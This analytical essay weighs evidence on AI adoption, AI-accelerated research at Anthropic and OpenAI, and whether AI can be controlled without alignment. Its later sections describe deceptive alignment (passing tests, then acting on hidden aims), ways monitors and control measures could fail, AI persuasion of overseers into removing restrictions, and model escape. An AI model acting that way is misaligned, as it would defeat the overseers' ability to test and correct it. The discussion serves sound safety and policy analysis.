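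The doctor in this example still makes the decision, so widespread use of this kind is compatible with the claim that unsupervised AI spreads slowly. Another of the group's examples is harder to answer. In April 2025, several journalists noticed that President Trump's tariffs resembled what popular chatbots recommended when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI for this. But if a staff member had used it, one short session would have affected an entire country's trade. Time spent using AI can therefore be a poor guide to its influence.

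The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so the group sees nothing to stop them from using each new model in their research immediately. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. The group concedes that factories will adopt AI more slowly because they may need robots and new equipment, but it expects a superintelligent system to help with such bottlenecks, for instance by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

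The group also disputes the limit on learning. Self-driving cars needed two decades of practice, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months. The group concludes that today's AI uses data inefficiently and that future systems need not. This is a reasonable objection to any fixed limit on how fast AI can learn, although a teenager has already spent years learning how the physical world behaves. The objection is weaker against the point about social cost. A drug trial takes time partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients, and more efficient learning would speed it up only if researchers could learn enough from fewer patients or a shorter wait.

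### Who uses AI, and how much

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, the share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. If it kept rising at the same rate, half of all firms would be using AI by late 2029. That would be fast compared with electrification, but a firm can answer yes even if only one department used AI once.

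The wording of the Census Bureau's question affects the measured trend in AI use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and then broadened the question to any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent answered yes in September 2025 and about 30 per cent in February 2026, but these two figures are not comparable. Under the broader question, the share of these firms answering yes reached 40.7 per cent by October. The Bureau then had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The next two results for all firms, 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, show no obvious break.

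Other estimates are much higher because they count different things. The Census figure counts a corner shop and a large bank as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, put adoption at 18 per cent of firms last winter, but at 32 per cent when it gave larger employers more weight. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals in another survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The gap between individuals and firms fits the AI Futures Project's claim that people start using AI before their institutions do.

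The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. This figure appears to come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, whose customers may not be typical. The Census survey is nationally representative, so it is more reliable for firms as a whole.

Data on how much people use AI at work favour Narayanan and Kapoor. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a similar gap among graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of those who used AI, 18 per cent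 had fully integrated it into their core operations.

### Profits and software

The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people is how much they will pay for it, and notes that this amount is growing unusually fast. *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026*, a collection by the software vendor Fullstory, includes a forecast that AI spending will reach $2.7 trillion in 2026. Spending on this scale shows that buyers expect a great deal from AI, but some of it pays for benefits they have not yet received.

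Profits are a better test of whether those benefits have arrived. Fullstory also reports a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. In the same survey, 44 per cent said they were scaling it up across the organisation, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, but only 37 per cent reported a positive effect on profit before interest and tax. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years, though executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

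Software development provides more detailed evidence of how AI use affects results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers' use of AI with their records on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

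Much less of this reached the public. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers using AI started 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They blame human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero means production needs the two in fixed proportions, while a very high one means either could replace the other.

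With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26 per cent if AI and human effort start out equal and count equally, and human effort stays fixed. In the standard formula economists use for such cases, output is ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3), where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort. If both are 1, output is 1. As *A* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, output approaches the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

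Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to transform, because models are good at code and regulation is light. The study therefore strongly supports the normal technology view of the present. It can't settle the longer-term question, because the elasticity describes tools that leave some of the work to people. If AI could also review code and decide what to build, human effort would no longer limit output in the same way. Even then, users would still have limited time for the additional apps.

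### Jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among workers the same age in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

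The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share who lost their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed the original finding to interest rates, although the Stanford team had tried to control for other economic shocks. If AI is responsible, it has affected one group of workers within a few years, well before any transformation of the whole economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect different sectors at different times, so the finding is compatible with their view, but policymakers would have less time to help young workers than the word "decades" suggests.

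### What the delay allows

Together, the figures support the AI Futures Project's view of how quickly people try AI and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how slowly it changes what firms produce. People can get access to a chatbot in minutes, but they have to change their habits to use it. To become more productive, firms also have to reorganise work around it and remove whatever bottleneck comes next. But national averages provide almost no information about what a few AI companies do with their own models.

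Regulators can learn during the delay before AI is widely used. For example, they can study early failures in a few hospitals and write rules before most hospitals depend on the same kind of system. Kapoor and colleagues want trials such as CRUX to lengthen this period by showing what agents may soon be able to do on a large scale. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

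The spammers in that example would not have to wait for AI to spread through the economy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a spammer flooding the App Store would need to set up the agent only once, with a few hours' work and about $50. A spammer has no staff to retrain and does not need every submission to succeed, so unreliability is a much smaller obstacle than for a hospital. The same reasoning applies to more serious attacks that a small group can carry out with software alone. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded to Derek Thompson that slow change in jobs does not settle the question of safety. Companies and governments may therefore have to strengthen their defences while official surveys still show that most firms do not use AI.

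## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

An AI company can use each new model in its own research as soon as the model works, even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly. If AI can do that research well enough, a company could move from a harmless model to a dangerous one without releasing anything in between. Laws that take effect when a product goes on sale would then come too late, and governments would need rules about what happens inside the company, such as a proposed legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. If progress depends instead on things outside the company, such as data from real use, new abilities will reach the public gradually and rules on deployment may be enough.

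METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, and that tests just before release are therefore an inadequate way to manage the risk.

### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement gets harder as it proceeds, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement takes more work than the last. It sustains itself only if each gain in AI ability raises research output by more than the added difficulty lowers it.

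Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 10 per cent, but the next 10 per cent improvement requires 20 per cent more output. The extra research then improves AI by only 5 per cent. Each gain is half the size of the one before, so the strength of the loop is 0.5. The next gains are 2.5 per cent and 1.25 per cent, and the total (adding the percentages for simplicity) levels off at 20 per cent.

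If the next 10 per cent improvement requires only 8 per cent more output, a first gain of 10 per cent leads to gains of 12.5, 15.6 and then 19.5 per cent. The strength is 1.25, and progress keeps speeding up until something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, limits it.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make a large difference to progress. A loop with a strength *r* below one multiplies the improvements that come from other sources, such as human ideas or more computing power, by 1/(1 − *r*). A company whose loop has a strength of 0.5 could therefore see its progress double.

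The strength could also rise over time as AI takes over more of the research, or fall as discoveries get harder. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes another way progress could slow. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks that are hard to automate fill more of each researcher's day, and a shortage of computing power for experiments may matter more once other bottlenecks are gone.

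### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the loop is METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), records of how efficient its algorithms had become, counts of code written, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

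METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Unreleased models account for part of this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one could still have argued from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

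METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but also called that estimate very uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team.

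Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

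Employees gave much larger estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait days for a training run to finish.

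In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much coding agents had sped up research at Anthropic. He started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated, the agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. He presented this as a personal opinion that others at METR did not share. His assumption about the code is also a large one, since a model can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

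### Doubts about the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

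That makes METR's independence important. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on their cooperation for access, and that some of its staff have close friends who work at them. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to withdraw from the project.

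Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. The company had publicised signs of acceleration, including in its filing for the share sale. But METR reviewed Anthropic's August public risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

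A rival explanation is that Anthropic bought more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who wrote about transparency with Kokotajlo in 2024, replies in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that companies also use huge amounts of computing power to run finished models, which write code, design experiments and generate training data. He says this use has grown enormously since METR's baseline period. Ball now works at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and says the newsletter gives only his own views.

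Ball's point still leaves AI as part of the explanation, because the extra computing power speeds up research by running AI agents. But it suggests that the loop depends on money. If each round of improvement requires spending much more on chips and electricity, progress will slow when investors stop paying, even if the models are still getting better at research.

METR listed other reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks is about to speed up progress again.

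METR could be right about the past year even if the loop is still well short of sustaining itself. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, it has multiplied that pace by about 1.7, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4 in the formula above. This calculation is rough, and it would understate the loop's strength if the newest models have not yet had time to affect research.

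### The case that the loop is weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a lower estimate in a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale used here. At that strength, an initial gain of 10 per cent would grow to between 11 and 12.5 per cent. He still expects very rapid progress, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

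Naam relies heavily on data that OpenAI published in September about its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimated that they reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about 15 minutes. In METR's benchmark of coding tasks, the Mythos Preview model reached 80 per cent on tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. He admits that the tasks differ, so the ratio is not exact. Still, an agent that needs help every hour cannot run a project that lasts for months.

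Naam also separates the kinds of self-improvement that already exist from the kind that people fear. AI makes human researchers more productive, and large models can train smaller ones. He expects models to eventually improve themselves without human help, but he thinks diminishing returns would still apply and only a major conceptual breakthrough could produce a runaway loop. He refers readers to a guide by Tom Cunningham for the many other senses of "recursive self-improvement".

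OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, released on 18 November, gives newer figures. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but at only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) points out. These figures support Naam's point about reliability but show that it could quickly go out of date.

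The same release allows a check on the overall pace. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate for the best models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17 per cent higher, a much smaller increase than the doubling at Anthropic. If AI caused the whole difference, the loop strength would be about 0.15, within Naam's range. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different periods and sets of models.

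OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The agents could be worth that much to researchers and still add little to the company's overall pace, if they mostly save time on work that was not holding progress back.

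Narayanan and Kapoor's group tested the creative part of research more directly in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they fit the pattern in OpenAI's figures, in which agents carry out a plan much better than they choose one.

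### Timelines and the grading of AI 2027

METR's assessment had its greatest effect on the AI Futures Project. Five days after it was published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's numbers into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

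The forecast centres on when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human team in the world without AI. Kokotajlo had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

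They used several methods. One linearly extrapolates the recent improvement in models' "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments are worth running) and gives a date of July or September 2027. Another extrapolates the productivity gains that employees report and gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moved the date later, because it ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

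Several of these methods depend on the same year of data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced their forecast more than any other source. If the true speed-up is close to METR's low figure of 1.3, much of the reason for the change in their forecast disappears. They also had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong, and called that part of their analysis highly preliminary.

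The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034 (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but changes this large show how uncertain each date is.

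Whether AI 2027 looks too slow or too fast so far depends on the measure. It looks slow beside the speed-up that METR attributes to AI at Anthropic, although the scenario's multipliers cover only progress in algorithms and METR's covers all progress. It looks fast when Naam judges it by the work that agents can do alone. By his account, the scenario had AI succeeding at 80 per cent of 11-hour tasks by July 2026. Those tasks are about 44 times as long as the ones on which he found that success rate inside OpenAI. Both assessments may be accurate, because a company can get a great deal of help from agents that still need supervision.

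Some people who share the group's fears think it has gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that others now expect superintelligence that year. He also advises against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, because small errors in measuring an acceleration can shift the predicted dates of its later stages by years.

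### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks people have confused the argument by using one phrase for two processes. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the rails for new lines. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

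Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence that weak recursion is under way at Anthropic, on a large and growing scale, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them, following goals that managers had set. Naam similarly notes that in Anthropic's own data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

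Ball's policy follows from this distinction. He wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, as well as audits, incident disclosure and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also use it to monitor their agents, strengthen security and study alignment. OpenAI would lose much from such a ban, so readers may want to discount his opposition somewhat, but the audits he supports would also burden the company.

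The distinction is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. No single step like these would mark the point where a company handed over control.

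AI research could also accelerate without AI becoming autonomous. A company whose staff still chose every goal could have a loop strength above one if AI did nearly all the remaining work. Ball expects that weak recursion could raise capabilities faster than ever before over the next year or so, including in fields where they could do great damage, such as biology and cryptography. A law that required human control but did not address the pace might leave staff approving changes they no longer had time to understand.

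### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that a more general system would have to learn from real-world use. A system that runs a hospital, for example, needs experience of how patients and staff respond. Each further improvement would soon require data that extra research could not supply, so the difficulty would rise sharply and the loop's strength would fall below one.

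METR's finding that data would probably not hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months only slightly weakens this reply, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where a computer can often mark the answers and models can practise without outside help. Naam likewise expects AI to become superhuman first in mathematics and parts of programming, and does not think this will automatically give it superhuman judgement elsewhere.

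The reply is weaker as a guide to safety than as a forecast about general intelligence, because some dangerous abilities need little experience of the outside world. A company can let a model practise breaking into the company's own computers, where each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. A system could therefore become much better at cyberattacks through a feedback loop without learning to do work such as running a hospital. If that system escaped or someone stole it before the company released it, rules on deployment would come too late.

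Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI does not yet show recursive self-improvement, since people still direct the research at both companies. But the evidence weakens any confident claim that it is far off. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not write the report, thought the evidence showed that the company had already met that definition.

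Governments currently learn about such changes only when a company decides to share them. METR had access to Anthropic because the company invited it, and nobody has published a comparable outside study of OpenAI's research. OpenAI has proposed legally requiring AI companies to track and publish indicators of self-improvement. This rule would give regulators some warning if Naam is wrong about the strength of the loop, and it would do little harm if he is right.

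## Whether AI can be kept under control without being aligned

If AI research accelerates, companies will run very capable systems before anyone knows how to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can still keep such systems safe by limiting what the systems can do. The AI Futures Project expects those limits to fail once the systems surpass the people supervising them. By late 2026, persuasion experiments, forecasting contests and a series of break-ins by companies' own AI agents had tested parts of both positions.

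### From capability to power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps. Growing capability gives an AI system more power, and the powerful system then escapes human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so preventing this outcome requires blocking one of the two steps.

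People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, so that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think preventing the system from gaining dangerous power is a more promising defence than alignment. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which requires more than capability. For example, a program that can find flaws in any bank's software has little power while it runs on a computer with no network connection.

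Most of the controls that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends come from older branches of engineering. Suppose a company uses an AI system to pay its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the company gives the system access to only one payment account. Monitoring software alerts an employee when the system does something unusual, such as paying a supplier it has never dealt with. A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes a set limit. If the system crashes, a fail-safe holds the money back. Each transfer becomes final only after a day, so staff have time to reverse mistakes. Auditors test the system before the company adopts it and at intervals afterwards. These measures can work even if nobody knows the system's goals.

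Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have simple, reliable AI systems watch the more capable ones and refer uncertain or risky decisions to people than have a person approve every action. They expect case-by-case approval to fail because the person starts approving everything without looking, or because a competitor with a faster and less safe system takes the business. They predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work.

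Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want these controls, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently. People can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have caused. The incentive to be careful is therefore strongest when harm is visible and easy to trace to the company responsible.

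### Earlier tests and deception

Organisations usually try out a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case against catastrophic misalignment on this habit. They discuss a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, including those people need to survive. They then consider a simpler machine, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that a system with so little common sense would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

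This argument works well for a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well for one that understands them, has other aims and behaves well because it can tell that people are testing it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a system would pass each early test, receive more power as a result and act on its real aims only when nobody could stop it. An aligned system would pass the same tests, so testers could not use good results to tell the two apart.

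Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect developers to work on it before and after release. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no employer can do with a dishonest member of staff, and they can use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. If they miss it, the model still has to get past the defences of whatever it tries to attack.

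These advantages depend on further work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the value of looking inside a model depends on the model's design and on how much developers invest in interpretability, the study of what a model is computing. AI systems that monitor other AI systems also have to be trustworthy. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, both copies may have the same fault.

The AI Futures Project agrees that any safety plan should include control. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. The group grants that ordinary controls might work indefinitely on the kind of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee. But it expects AI to become far more capable than that, and sees control as a way to gain time in the early stages.

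The group explains why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop most criminals but not Mossad. Organisations with opponents like that also have to worry about loyalty. The CIA has to consider whether some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is. The group thinks a superintelligent system would be an opponent on this scale, so building one with no wish to harm us would be safer than relying on defences against it.

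The analogy is a good argument for alignment research, but a weaker one against control. Intelligence agencies check their employees' loyalty and also restrict what each employee can see, because the checks sometimes fail. The analogy also assumes that AI will outmatch its overseers as badly as an intelligence service outmatches a private citizen. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this. They argue that the overseers will have AI too, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

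### Two predictions about human limits

Based on this belief, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both skills matter for control because a system much better than its overseers at forecasting could make plans they would not anticipate, and a superhuman persuader could talk them into removing its restrictions.

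They reason that chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. A common measure of forecasting accuracy shows how this could be true. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster estimates it as *q*. The forecaster's expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², and a lower score is better. If *p* is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21, because the event itself is uncertain. A forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. If experts are usually this close to the truth, AI could do only slightly better.

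The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and others found ways to combine many people's forecasts into more accurate ones. Similarly, someone who had never left their village could not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan would be. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room for improvement.

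### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments. The preprint first appeared in June and now includes a follow-up survey. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

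The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than that. Among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the researchers found none who did better than AI's average after allowing for chance.

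AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. The people they talked to mostly could not tell when the claims were false.

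Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it mattered a great deal in these conversations. They could reply that the researchers denied people a simple tool by disabling copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may have slowed the human persuaders, who in other settings could have pasted in prepared answers.

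The first three experiments do not test the prediction, since participants only had to give an opinion. The fourth came closer because it involved money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional canvassers achieved. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

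This does not meet the terms either. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Someone who donates a pound to help children has not clearly acted against their own interests. The effects also faded. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the researchers could detect no effect on a new donation four and a half months after the donation experiment. The prediction therefore remains untested, but the results are evidence against the assumption behind it, because trained persuaders turned out to be well short of the limit of persuasion, at least in text conversations with strangers.

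Self-interest may be the wrong condition to test when the concern is control. An employee who believes an AI system is safe could remove its restrictions without seeing this as against their own interests, and AI was very good at changing beliefs in these experiments. A real overseer would have some protection that the participants lacked, such as knowing that they were dealing with an AI and having time to check its claims. The results also suggest limiting how much and how quickly a system can write to its overseers, which would be an inexpensive precaution.

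### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, which is not significantly different from zero (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, also not significantly different from zero. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

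AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to humans and bots. An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning, as Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But the Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots, likened these results to exhibition matches rather than rigorous contests.

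The same article reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI to be probably level with skilled humans on the institute's own benchmark, meaning that the data did not show a difference between them. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since they predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better.

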